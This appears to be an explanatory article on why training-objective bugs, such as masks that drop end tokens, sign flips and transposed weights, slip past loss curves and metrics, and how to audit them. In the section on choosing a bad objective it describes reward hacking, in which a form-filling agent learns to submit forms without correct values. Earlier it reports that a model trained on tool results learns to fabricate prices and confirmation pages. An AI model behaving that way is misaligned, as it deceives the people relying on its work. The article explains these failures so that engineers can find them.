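# Why bugs that corrupt a model's training objective escape loss curves and automated checks

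## Objective bugs and how a training run is normally watched

Training a machine learning model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve some quantity step by step. The intended objective is the quantity the developers want to improve, and the implemented objective is the one the training code actually computes and improves. An objective bug is a mistake in code or data handling that makes the two differ. Such a bug usually causes no crash or error message, and the loss curve, which plots the training loss as the code computes it against training steps, still slopes downward.

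One example comes from the forum of Hugging Face, whose open-source libraries many people use to train language models. In the thread *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*, a user describes fine-tuning distilgpt2, a small language model, by training it further on new texts. The user had added an end token, a symbol that tells the generating program to stop, after some of the texts. The loss kept falling, but the finished model never produced the end token and ran on to the maximum length every time. The data code adds a padding token to short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length, and the library leaves padding out of the loss. A participant eventually found that they had chosen the end token as the padding token. The library therefore left out every end token too, so no part of the loss trained the model to stop.

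Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for its fine-tuning library, warns against giving the two tokens the same identifier. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar, more recent mistake, in which the loss mask for the language model GLM-5.3-Flash left out the token that ends a reply.

### The training loop

A fine-tuning run repeats a short series of operations thousands of times. One training example on Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* page pairs the question "What color is the sky?" with the answer "It is blue." The data code first combines the pair into one text using a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking and where each turn ends. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an integer.

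The code builds a loss mask along with the tokens. The mask is a list of which tokens count toward the loss, and in training for conversation it normally includes the answer and excludes the question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model should learn to write replies, and that a loss on the question wastes part of the training signal and can lead the model to memorize prompts.

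In the forward pass the model reads the tokens and assigns, at each position, a probability to every possible next token. The loss compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next:

L = −(1/M) · Σ mₜ · log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, mₜ is 1 if the mask keeps that token and 0 if it drops it, and M is the number of tokens kept. A token that the model gives a probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the sum, while an improbable one adds a lot. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 to each of an answer's four tokens and 0.001 to the end token that follows. The loss is about 1.94 with the correct mask and 0.69 with a mask that drops the end token, so the faulty run looks better.

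The backward pass then computes the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each parameter were changed slightly on its own. The optimizer moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and the loop repeats with the next batch. In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, Tran and Dang (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 168,574 medical question-answer pairs in batches of 16, so one pass through the data took 10,536 updates.

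The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters along with what it needs to resume, such as the optimizer's internal state and the position in the data. The parameters also change format several times between the released model and the software that serves the trained model to users. Wen and colleagues note that a fault in one of these conversions usually raises no error.

Reinforcement learning replaces the target text with a reward, a number that scores what the model itself wrote. The score may come from a second model that has learned human preferences, or from a program such as a unit test or an exact-answer check. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training with program-based rewards, describes a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several replies to the same prompt, the reward code scores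 each one, and the training code compares each score with the others in the group. The update then makes the tokens of the better replies more likely and those of the worse replies less likely. If every reply in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group.

The loss mask also matters when a model browses the web or calls tools, because its transcripts mix its own words with web pages and tool results, and only its own words should count toward the loss. According to Verma, a model that trains on tool results learns to make them up, including prices and confirmation pages, while the loss falls smoothly.

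### What teams watch

Hugging Face's trainer logs the loss, the gradient norm, the learning rate and a few other figures by default. Reward-based runs add the reward and its spread, and most teams also run some evaluation on data the model has not seen. The usual signals are these:

| Signal | What it measures | What people look for |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Average loss over the tokens that the mask keeps, since the last log entry | A steady fall without jumps |
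| Held-out loss | The same loss on examples outside the training set, at regular intervals | A fall that roughly follows the training loss |
| Gradient norm | The overall size of the gradient, before the code caps it | Spikes, which often come before a run blows up |
| Logged reward | Average reward of the model's replies, and how much the replies in a group differ | A rise in the average, with some spread left |
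| Benchmark scores | Results on a fixed set of test tasks | Improvement over the starting model |

Teams differ in how carefully they take these readings. Tran and Dang computed held-out loss every 250 updates on the same 512 examples, so that the choice of examples could not change the curve. Verma also recommends watching entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens) and KL divergence (how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from). Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps or when the divergence passes roughly 0.5, and claims that such signals typically appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. These thresholds come from Verma's own runs on one or a few GPUs and are meant as starting points.

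Most of these alarms test whether training is stable. They fire when the model collapses into repeating itself, when gradients explode, or when the model changes too much too quickly. The forum user's run had none of these problems. Benchmark scores more directly measure whether the model learned the right thing, but they tend to arrive late, and a disappointing score can have causes other than a bug, such as unsuitable data or too little training.

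### Which faults are objective bugs

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) sorts bugs by their symptoms. Crash bugs end in an exception, a hang or a memory error. Silent bugs cause none of these, but produce wrong outputs or gradients, or degrade performance. Objective bugs are silent, but many silent bugs don't affect the objective.

A crash is the easiest kind of failure to notice, although finding its cause may take days. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with an unusual attention mechanism, on documents of up to 67,877 tokens. One component compared every token with every block of the text, so its memory use grew with the square of the length, and the run stopped at step 2 when the GPUs ran out of memory.

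Other faults leave the objective correct but slow the run or weaken its learning. Tran and Dang drove their training program from several programming languages. Go's garbage collector, which frees unused memory, did not track the memory that the program held on the GPU. By update 20 the run was 2.6 times slower, with identical losses. Weakened learning is harder to notice. In one configuration that Wen and colleagues tested, the program stored the parameters in bf16, a 16-bit number format, and updated them in place with a very small learning rate. Many updates were smaller than the gap between neighboring numbers in that format, so rounding erased them. The loss looked normal, although 92% of the sampled parameters that a step should have changed kept their old value.

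An objective bug changes the training target, so further training brings the model closer to the wrong one. *torchtest2* (2026), a paper on automatic checks for model code, describes a program from a collection of real bugs that shuffles the inputs and labels independently. Each input then carries some other example's label, so the model can learn at most how common each label is. The missing end token does less damage because the model still trains as intended on the rest of the reply, which also makes the bug easier to overlook.

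Finally, a team can choose a bad objective and code it correctly. Verma describes an agent that fills in web forms and earns its reward from a program that checks its work. If that program checks only that the agent submitted the form, the agent learns to submit forms whether or not the values are right. Researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking when a model scores well on an objective in a way its designers did not want. Debugging the training loop will not remove the problem, because the code correctly implements the objective.

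This last case differs from an objective bug in what the developers intended, which the code does not record. Hugging Face's trainer has a setting that computes the loss over the whole text, question included. A team that gets the same loss through an indexing error, rather than by choosing that setting, has a bug, even though the two programs may compute identical numbers. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, defines a bug as a flaw that makes existing conditions differ from required ones, so someone has to have stated the requirement.

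Some silent bugs are hard to classify. If a training loop doesn't clear the old gradient before computing the next one, the loss is right, but each update follows a sum of past gradients. If the code never resets a running average, the reported numbers are wrong, but the model is unaffected. The same fault can also change class with the software version. Verma reports that the chat template of the model Qwen3.5 lacks the markers that Hugging Face's library uses to find the assistant's replies. When a user asks for a loss on replies only, some versions of the library stop with an error. Others return a mask of all zeros, so no token counts, and training continues. Verma says the loss curve can look plausible even then, though an average over no tokens is zero divided by zero, so the plotted value must depend on how the library handles that.

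### The oracle problem

A programmer can test a sorting program by comparing its output with a list sorted by hand. Software testers call the source of the correct answer an oracle. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) defines the oracle problem as a situation where a test's result is extremely difficult or impossible to check. Zhang and colleagues consider machine learning an especially bad case of this, and cite Davis and Weyuker's older remark that nobody would need to write such programs if the correct answers were known.

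Nobody knows in advance what a training run's loss should be at step 5,000, or what values the parameters should have at the end. Earlier runs give a rough idea, but a new model, dataset or learning rate shifts the curve by an unknown amount. Tran and Dang add that each update starts from the result of the one before, so an early error affects every later update. They also point out that training involves chance, so even two correct runs will not match exactly.

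At one stage of their own project, their program laid out the training text in a generic chat format instead of the one the model had already been trained on. Every training metric looked healthy, but held-out loss was 5.8% higher than that of a second, independently written training program. Without that second loss for comparison, they would have had no reason to think theirs was too high.

Even a purpose-built checking system can miss such a bug. When Wen and colleagues judge a whole run, they have no reference run to compare it with, so the run passes if it followed its published recipe and trained stably to the end. One run that passed had loaded the model gpt-oss-20b with some of its weight matrices transposed. Its loss started at 17.08, instead of the 1.48 that a correct load gives, and then fell. An engineer who knew the usual starting value would have been suspicious at once, but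 the rule did not take the value of the loss into account.

Individual parts of a run are easier to judge than the whole because many of them have a known right answer. A resumed run should start from exactly the state that the checkpoint saved, and a formula in the code should match the formula in the paper it comes from. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a faulty line in Hugging Face's version of GRPO. For each token, the method uses the ratio of the probability that the current model gives it to the probability it had when the model wrote the reply. During one correction step, the faulty line replaced each token's ratio with an average over the whole reply. The loss decreased and the reward curves looked normal, but the gradients were wrong for the entire run. Bajaj argues that no measurement taken during training could have exposed the error without a comparison with the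 specification. The argument is theoretical, but a contributor did find the error by comparing the code with the published description of the DeepSeek-V3 model.

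## Why a network trains smoothly on the wrong objective

A falling loss curve shows that the optimizer is lowering the loss that the code computes, which may not be the loss that the developers intended. A short calculation shows why the computed loss falls either way, and when the intended loss falls with it. Below, L is the intended loss and M is the computed loss, and both depend on the model's parameters, θ. (In the earlier loss formula, M was instead the number of kept tokens.)

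### Gradient descent on two losses

The gradient ∇M has one entry per parameter, and gradient descent moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If the steps are infinitely small, the parameters follow

dθ/dt = −∇M

and the chain rule then gives the rate at which M changes:

dM/dt = ∇M · dθ/dt = −|∇M|²

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A square is never negative, so M falls until its gradient reaches zero, whatever M measures. Code that averages the loss over the wrong tokens, or compares predictions with the wrong labels, still produces a quantity with a gradient, and gradient descent lowers it just as reliably.

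The same rule gives the change in the intended loss:

dL/dt = −∇L · ∇M

This product is positive, and L falls, as long as the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees. Once the angle exceeds 90 degrees, L rises while M keeps falling.

The intended loss is L = M + D, where M is the loss the network trains on and D is whatever the bug removed or changed. L is certain to fall while ∇M is longer than ∇D. Early in training ∇M is usually large, so a bug that affects a small part of the objective leaves both losses falling. Near the minimum of M, ∇M shrinks toward zero, but ∇D may not. The harm therefore tends to appear late, after a long stretch of real improvement.

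Real training takes steps of a definite size, the learning rate η. If β is the largest curvature of M, meaning the fastest rate at which its gradient can change as the parameters move, one step satisfies

M(θ − η∇M) ≤ M(θ) − η(1 − βη/2)|∇M|²

So M falls at every step if η is below 2/β. The intended loss L, whose largest curvature is β′, falls at a given step if η is below 2(∇L · ∇M)/(β′|∇M|²). This limit shrinks to zero as the two gradients approach a right angle. If the learning rate is too high for M, the loss curve jumps or explodes, and the team lowers the rate until the curve is smooth. This tunes the learning rate to M, whatever M is. In practice each batch gives only an estimate of the gradient, so M falls on average and not at every step.

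*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) aims to train a network on a side task only while it helps the main one, and uses the angle between the two tasks' gradients to decide. In its simplest illustration, the main loss is (θ − 10)² and the side loss is θ². Starting from θ = −20, lowering the side loss moves θ toward 0 and therefore closer to 10, but at θ = 5 it moves θ away from 10. The method follows the side gradient only while it is within 90 degrees of the main gradient. In a test with unrelated image classes, it didn't switch off the unhelpful task until around step 15,000, perhaps because estimates of the angle from small batches are noisy. A team with an objective bug can't easily use this method, because it needs the gradient of the intended loss and the faulty program computes only the gradient of M.

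### A two-parameter example

Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y. The intended loss is half the squared distance to the point (1, 0), but a mistake in the code puts the target at (1, 1):

L = ½[(x − 1)² + y²]

M = ½[(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²]

Training starts at (0, 0) and moves along a straight line to (1, 1). At a point (s, s) on that line, M is (1 − s)² and L is ½[(1 − s)² + s²]. The product of the gradients is (1 − s)(1 − 2s), which is positive for the first half of the line and negative for the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, the run goes as follows:

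| Step | Parameters | M (plotted) | L (intended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 3 | (0.27, 0.27) | 0.531 | 0.302 |
| 7 | (0.52, 0.52) | 0.229 | 0.250 |
| 15 | (0.79, 0.79) | 0.042 | 0.337 |
| 30 | (0.96, 0.96) | 0.002 | 0.459 |
| 50 | (0.99, 0.99) | 0.000 | 0.495 |

M shrinks by 19% at every step, while L halves in the first seven steps and then climbs back toward 0.5, so the finished model is as far from the intended target as the untrained one. Training moved x to its intended value of 1, but it also moved y away from its correct starting value.

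The curvature of M is 1 in every direction, so any learning rate below 2 lowers M. A rate of 1 reaches (1, 1) in a single step, and a rate of 2.1 makes M grow, which is visible in the curve. The curve of M doesn't reveal that the target is wrong at any learning rate.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same rise and fall in agents that optimize a faulty reward. They built small simulated environments, such as grids and trees of states, and drew a true reward and a series of faulty substitutes for each. They then computed how an agent would behave as it optimized each substitute more strongly. The true reward typically kept rising or rose and then fell, and it fell from a peak in 19.3% of the experiments. The substitutes were blends of the true reward and an unrelated random one, so the figure doesn't estimate how often real reward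 bugs end in a decline. The explanation is again geometric. If the angle between the two rewards, treated as vectors, is under 90 degrees, optimizing one almost always improves the other at first.

The intended loss can also level off after its initial fall instead of rising. In the earlier illustration of the missing end token, suppose training raises the probability of each of the four answer tokens to 1 and leaves the end token's at 0.001. The plotted loss falls to 0, but the intended loss falls only from 1.94 to 1.38, because the end token accounts for all of the remaining loss.

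### An inverted sign

The worst case for the intended loss is M = −L, which can come from one extra or missing minus sign. The gradients then point in exactly opposite directions:

dM/dt = −|∇L|²  and  dL/dt = +|∇L|²

L rises exactly as fast as M falls. In the two-parameter example, the parameters would move directly away from (1, 0), and with a learning rate of 0.1 their distance from it would grow by 10% per step. After 50 steps, L would have risen from 0.5 to about 6,900, and M would have fallen in a smooth curve from −0.5 to about −6,900.

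This mistake is easy to catch, since neither a squared distance nor the usual language-model loss can be negative. Rewards, however, can be positive or negative. If the reward code returns the negative of the intended score, the logged reward rises as the replies get worse, and a score that ranges from −3 to 3 still has that range after the flip.

Training on human preferences has a similar weakness. A reward model learns from pairs of replies, each marked with the one that people preferred. If a program swaps the preferred and rejected replies, the model learns to prefer the worse one. With either order, an untrained model that scores both replies equally starts at a loss of 0.69, the loss for a 50/50 guess. The loss also falls equally well, because reversing the sign of the model's final layer turns one problem into the other.

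### Spare capacity

A large network can lower M even when its training data make no sense. For *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), researchers replaced the labels of an image dataset with random ones. Networks trained with the same settings as for the true labels learned the random labels perfectly. They needed several passes through the training set before they began to fit it, but then converged quickly. When the researchers corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fit the training set perfectly, but took longer as the share of wrong labels grew.

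These networks had memorized the examples and learned nothing about images. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that their accuracy on new pictures from a dataset with ten classes was no better than guessing, or 10%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still considers it a puzzle that networks with so much spare capacity generalize well when the labels are correct.

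When a program shuffles inputs and labels separately, as the one in *torchtest2* does, the training loss depends on how often it shuffles. If it shuffles once and keeps the mismatched pairs, a large enough network can memorize them, and the training loss can approach zero. The training curve then looks healthy, but the network does poorly on correctly labeled new data. If the program shuffles again on every pass, the network has no fixed pairs to memorize. With ten equally common classes, the loss then flattens near 2.30, the value for giving all ten classes equal probability, and this plateau is a visible warning. Language models often see each training text only once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorize in this way.

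### Compensation

Networks can also work around a mistake and still do much of the intended task. For example, a program that mirrors some training images to add variety must also reverse any label that depends on left and right, such as the direction of an arrow. If the programmer forgets to do this, the network can still work quite well, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's blog post *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), because it learns to recognize mirrored images and reverses its answer for them.

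It can do this only if mirrored images look different, for example because writing in the picture runs backward. For images without such a clue, the network sees the same kind of picture with both labels. If half the images are mirrored, it can do no better on the images without a clue than a 50% guess, so its loss on them is at least 0.69 on average. The average loss over the dataset therefore depends on how many images contain a clue, and it can end up only somewhat higher than it should be. The network labels unmirrored photos with a clue correctly, so test results on such photos could look nearly normal.

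Karpathy's post gives several more cases. Rearranging a block of numbers in the wrong order can mix information between the examples in a batch. Training usually still works, because the network learns to ignore what comes from the other examples. A programmer who means to cap the gradient may cap the loss by mistake. The gradient is then zero wherever the loss exceeds the cap, so the hardest examples stop contributing to training. An indexing error can also give a text model the token it is supposed to predict. The model can then reach a very low loss by copying that token, but it has nothing to copy when it generates text on its own. Karpathy concludes, from experience and not from a count, that a misconfigured network will usually train but "silently work a bit worse."

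A network can compensate for a bug only if its input still contains the information it needs and the implemented loss still rewards the right answer. Mirrored images often meet both conditions. The missing end token fails the second condition, because a model that stops correctly gets no lower loss than one that never stops. An inverted sign makes the right answer raise the loss, so a more capable network would do more damage.

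Training can also reduce the effect of damage to the model itself, as in the run that loaded gpt-oss-20b with transposed weight matrices. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of many small sub-networks. Wen and colleagues, who check training code at Amazon, found one transposed matrix in each of the model's 32 experts. Because the matrices are square, swapping their rows and columns doesn't change their shape, so no shape check caught the error.

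The normal starting loss of 1.48 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 23%. The damaged model started at 17.08, which corresponds to a probability of about 4 in 100 million. Guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of roughly 200,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.2, so the damaged model started out worse than chance. Gradient descent lowers M from a bad starting point too, so the loss curve still fell. Wen and colleagues found the error by reading the conversion code, and a comparison of one training step with a reference implementation confirmed it. In their tests of five models, at least 16 of the 32 silent problems occurred in runs that passed this stability check.

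### Errors of scale under adaptive optimizers

Plain gradient descent takes larger steps when the gradient is larger, so a loss that is accidentally 100 times too big would soon make training unstable. Most language models train with Adam or a close relative of it, which works differently. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient, m, and a running average of its square, v. It then moves the parameter by about

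η · m / √v

On Adam's first step, after bias correction, m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value, so a parameter with a gradient of 0.003 and one with a gradient of 0.3 both move by the learning rate, η. *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the method, lists among its advantages that rescaling the gradient doesn't change the size of the updates and that the learning rate roughly limits how large they can be. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) explains that the size of an update scales with the learning rate times the gradient in plain gradient descent, but with the learning rate alone in Adam.

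The cancellation also works separately for each parameter. According to *Unit Scaling* (2023), each parameter's gradient can be multiplied by its own factor, as long as that factor is positive and stays constant during training. This result ignores a tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. In Wen and colleagues' tests of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, split across eight GPUs, the program summed one group of gradients across the GPUs twice, so those weights received eight times their correct gradient while the loss fell. Adam would cancel a constant factor of eight, but not exactly if the program also caps the overall gradient, because the inflated group then affects the cap for all the others.

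Adam doesn't cancel errors that change the direction of the gradient. A reward-based run often adds a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, and a penalty that is 100 times too strong shifts the balance between reward and penalty. Dividing each batch's loss by all its tokens, instead of only those counted in the loss, gives less weight to batches with long questions and short answers. Adam's averages can't remove this factor because it changes from batch to batch. Adam also keeps the sign of a negative factor, so it follows an inverted objective as quickly as a correct one.

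Adam's limit on the size of each update also explains the earlier run in which rounding erased most updates to weights stored in bf16. Wen and colleagues were testing AdamW, a common variant, with a learning rate of 0.000005. Numbers in bf16 have only eight significant binary digits, so neighboring values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. An update of 0.000005 changes only weights smaller than about 0.002. Larger weights round back to their old values at each step, so their small updates never add up. They would add up in a program that keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights.

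The loss still looked normal, and the derivation helps to explain why. For small steps, the change in M is a sum over the parameters, and each parameter that moves against its own gradient reduces M. Removing most of the terms shrinks the sum but doesn't change its sign. The objective in this run was correct, so L fell as well, even though only a small fraction of the weights were learning.

### Bugs injected on purpose

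These mechanisms explain how a bug can leave a run looking normal, but not how often this happens. *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?* (Jia, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to measure this. The researchers took a small classifier that labels movie reviews as positive or negative, in three versions built on the libraries Theano, TensorFlow and Keras. A program then made one small change at a time to the code of the classifier or its library, such as replacing a plus with a minus, turning True into False, or adding 1 to a number. This produced 1,832 buggy versions, and the researchers trained each once on the same 10,662 reviews.

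About 60% of the buggy versions (1,101) finished without an error. Nearly all the rest crashed, and four hung. Among the versions that finished, the median accuracy was close to that of the unmodified programs. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the buggy and clean groups for Theano and TensorFlow, or for Keras after they removed five versions with impossible accuracies, such as 884,543. The accuracy plots showed 60 outliers, 50 of them unusually low.

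Some of the bugs that did lower accuracy affected the objective directly. One changed the default for label smoothing, a setting that blends the correct answer with the alternatives, from 0 to 1, so the program no longer trained on the true labels. Another raised the learning rate from 0.001 to 1.001. One buggy version scored higher than most clean ones, but the advantage disappeared in ten more runs. Bugs in data preparation code had less visible effects than bugs in the code that builds or trains the network, though only about 80 of the injected bugs were in data preparation code.

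The 60% overstates how well networks tolerate bugs, because some of the changes had no effect in these runs. In one case both branches of an altered condition gave the same result, and in another the altered code would have mattered only under different settings. The tests also compared whole groups, so they don't show that each surviving bug was harmless. The classifier was a small design from 2014, trained on short reviews, so the percentages may not apply to today's language models.

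Jia and colleagues also concluded that studies based on bug reports leave out bugs that hardly change the result, because these bugs are difficult to detect and so are seldom reported.

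## Metrics computed by the same code as the bug

A team that doubts its loss curve can check other metrics, such as held-out loss, average reward or a benchmark score. But the code that computes these metrics usually shares some functions with the code that computes the training objective. A bug in a shared function changes both the objective and the metric, so the two still agree.

Suppose a data-loading function has an off-by-one error and returns label k + 1 for an image of class k. The network learns to predict k + 1. The validation code gets its labels from the same function, so it counts these predictions as correct. Only code that reads the labels independently would count them as wrong.

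In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) created more than 6,600 faulty versions of working machine learning programs to test whether AI agents can repair them. One bug, an off-by-one error in label indexing, left the program's validation score at 0.953 while its test score fell to 0.017. The agents could run anything in the faulty program, but had neither the clean version nor a description of the bug. They repaired silent bugs like this one less often than bugs with visible effects, perhaps because a good validation score gave them no reason to keep looking.

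### The code each signal shares

In ordinary fine-tuning, the objective depends on the tokenizer, the chat template, the loss mask, the label shift and the normalization. The label shift lines up each position with the token that follows it, and the normalization divides the summed loss by the number of tokens. Reward-based runs add a reward function, and often some rescaling of its scores. A typical program shares this code with its metrics as follows:

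| Signal | Tokenizer | Chat template | Loss mask | Label shift | Reward function | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Held-out loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Usually |
| Logged reward | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | If the code logs it after rescaling |
| Benchmark score | Often | Often | No | No | Sometimes | No |

The training loss is computed entirely by the code that contains the bug, so it can't reveal a mistake in its own definition. Held-out loss applies the same functions to other examples, so it detects memorization, but a wrong mask or a doubled label shift affects both losses in the same way.

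The trainer runs the model somewhat differently on held-out data, which can introduce errors. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce LeWorldModel, a network that learns to predict how a simulated environment changes. In three of four runs, the held-out loss swung by more than 100% of its average with no trend, while the training loss was flat or falling. The network rescales its internal values using statistics from the current batch during training and from a running average during evaluation. The running average lagged behind the changing weights. One term of the loss was 107.1 in evaluation mode and 3.0 in training mode, and the gap closed when the weights stopped changing. The training loss was more reliable here, so a disagreement between two metrics doesn't by itself show which one is wrong.

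The logged reward usually comes from the same function that computes the reward for training, so an inverted sign in that function makes the curve rise while the replies get worse. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-2 with a flipped reward sign in 2019. If the sign error comes after the line that logs the reward, the curve falls instead, and the team is likely to notice.

A bug in code that runs after the reward is logged can also leave the reward curve unchanged. Verma describes one in Hugging Face's library, in a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for a whole reply. Under the default loss setting, the code combines an array with one value per reply and an array with one value per token. The library expands the smaller array to fit, which multiplies each reply's advantage (its score relative to the group) by its number of tokens. A 500-token reply then counts ten times as much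 as a 50-token reply with the same advantage. The logged reward is correct but does not reflect this weighting.

Similar shape errors occur in metrics. *torchtest2* lists a real program that computed accuracy on mismatched shapes. If such a program compares each of 32 predictions with each of 32 labels, it averages 1,024 comparisons. With ten equally common classes, a perfect network would score about 13%.

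A benchmark usually has its own scoring code, but it often shares with training the code that formats prompts and reads replies. Thinking Machines' documentation page *Rendering* describes one system that turns conversations into tokens for supervised training, reinforcement learning and deployment. The system's parser also reports how each reply ended. According to the page, benchmark grading accepts any clean ending, while the reward for correct format requires the expected stop signal. Sharing this code keeps the training format the same as the deployment format, but an error in it can affect both the objective and the benchmark.

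Benchmarks also inherit code from one another. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026), a study of programs that identify molecules from mass spectrometry data, found that reused components carried undocumented default settings into later methods and inflated their scores. Differences in the metric code changed the ranking of the methods even when the predictions were the same.

### The missing end token in GLM-5.3-Flash

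The loss mask for GLM-5.3-Flash left out the token that ends a reply. Wen and colleagues found most mistakes like this with a check that needs neither a GPU nor the model. The check runs every row of three datasets (general chat, reasoning, and questions about long documents) through the training framework's own data code. Separate code builds a second copy of the tokens and labels from the model's official chat template and tokenizer, and a row passes only if the two copies match exactly.

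This data check found most of the token and mask problems before any training run. All 11 silent ones first turned up in the group of checks that includes this one. Wen and colleagues report only these totals, not each bug's history, but the totals imply that the data check caught the missing end token before anyone spent GPU time on it.

Another team noticed a similar fault only after training. Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026) introduces an open-source library that produces the tokens, loss mask information and parsed replies for several model families. As hallerite (2026) explains in *feat(glm): make next-message role marker trainable after assistant turns*, replies in the chat format of GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 have no end token of their own. The marker that opens the next message, which may be a tool result, also serves as the stop signal. The library counted this marker as part of the next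 message, so the mask excluded it and only the last reply in each conversation trained the model to stop.

The developers saw the effect after fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air for 250 steps and running it twice on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The model solved 25.0% of the tasks and sometimes wrote between 50 and 283 tool calls in a single turn. The number of tool calls was the better clue, because a weak model or too little training could also have explained the score. The library already had a test that compared its tokens with those from the official template, but that test passed both before and after the repair because the tokens had always been right and only the mask was wrong.

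The fix makes the marker count toward the loss by default, but still excludes it when a caller explicitly selects assistant messages. An automated reviewer rated this a serious bug, while hallerite considers it the caller's choice. Who is right depends on what the caller meant to train on. Wen and colleagues do not say whether the GLM-5.3-Flash fault had the same cause.

### What the average hides

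Suppose a reply has 200 tokens that should count toward the loss, and the mask drops the last one. After training, the model has an average loss of 1.00 on the first 199 tokens and a loss of 8 on the end token, which means that it gives the end token a probability of about 1 in 3,000. A metric that uses the faulty mask reports 1.00. A metric with a separate, correct mask reports

(199 × 1.00 + 8) / 200 = 1.035

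The second figure is 3.5% higher, which is easy to miss, particularly if the team has no other figure to compare it with. With these losses, the increase is 7 divided by the number of tokens, or 35% for a 20-token reply and 0.35% for a 2,000-token reply. The bug is therefore harder to notice in longer replies.

The loss at the last position alone is 8, compared with about 1 elsewhere. A single sampled reply would reveal the problem just as clearly, because the model would run past the natural end of its answer in all but about one case in 3,000. But faulty generation code can also cause this. In *low loss but poor text*, Raschka recommends checking that this code loads the intended checkpoint and its matching tokenizer, and stops at the correct end token.

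Both signs depend on the model not having learned to stop. If training starts from a chat model that already ends its replies properly, the loss at the last position might be 0.1. The correct metric would be 0.9955, slightly better than the faulty one, and sampled replies would look normal until further training made the model less likely to end them properly. The count of tokens in the loss would be wrong from the start, at 199 instead of 200, whatever the model had learned.

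### Auditing a metric

An audit begins at the line that logs the metric and follows its inputs backward to the first function that the objective also uses. The metric can't be trusted to reveal a bug in that function or in anything that feeds it, though tracing alone doesn't show whether there is one. This step takes reading time but no computing, and the reading often extends into libraries. In Wen and colleagues' tests, 27 of the 61 problems lay in code that the training frameworks depended on. The shared part may also be in an unexpected place. Hugging Face's library builds the mask from markers inside a patched chat template, so an edit to the template can change the mask. Other programs search the finished text for the markers that show who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* points out that this tends to require a separate parser for each model family.

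The next step is to recompute the metric from the raw text with separate code. For a loss, a short script can apply the official template and tokenizer, mark the tokens that should count, run the model once over a few hundred examples and average the result. Comparing only the tokens and labels, as Wen and colleagues do, takes even less compute. If the script imports the training program's mask function, it will reproduce the bug. The comparison should also be tested by deleting one token from a copy of the mask and confirming that it fails. Wen and colleagues build a similar test into checks whose tolerance could hide a fault.

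Recomputing the loss with a separate program still misses errors in anything both programs use, such as the model's weights or the tokenizer file. If one person writes both programs, both can contain the same misunderstanding. The official template may also be wrong, which Prime Intellect claims is common. A correct loss doesn't show that the optimizer updated the weights correctly. Checking that requires a fuller comparison with a second implementation.

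Breaking the metric down by position or type of data keeps an average from hiding one bad token. The program has to store the loss of each token, about 100,000 numbers for 512 held-out replies of 200 tokens, so that it can average end tokens, tool calls, short replies or each source of data separately. It should report a count with each average, because a faulty mask removes the end tokens from the breakdown too. The table should keep the row for end tokens even when their count is zero, since that zero shows the bug and the table would look complete without the row.

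General tests of the mask can miss errors that these counts catch. Verma recommends checking that the mask is as long as the token list, contains only zeros and ones, and keeps at least one token. A mask that keeps 199 of 200 tokens passes all three tests. A participant in the forum thread *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True* suggests two lines of code that count the tokens in the loss and print them as text. This takes a minute, but the reader has to notice the missing symbol at the end. A breakdown also works only for categories someone thought to separate, and averages over small categories are noisy.

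If the objective combines several terms, the program should log each one separately, before it applies any sign or scale. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model with a reward made of several terms, one of which needed an instruction field from the data. In a pilot run, the field never reached the reward, and the term scored zero every time without raising an error, so the run effectively trained the model on a different reward. The total can still rise in such a case because the other terms improve, but a separate plot of the term would be flat at zero. The team's tests had caught three ways to exploit a draft of the reward, but they could not catch a missing input. The training program now exits at startup if the data contain no examples with instructions, and checks after training that such examples reached the reward.

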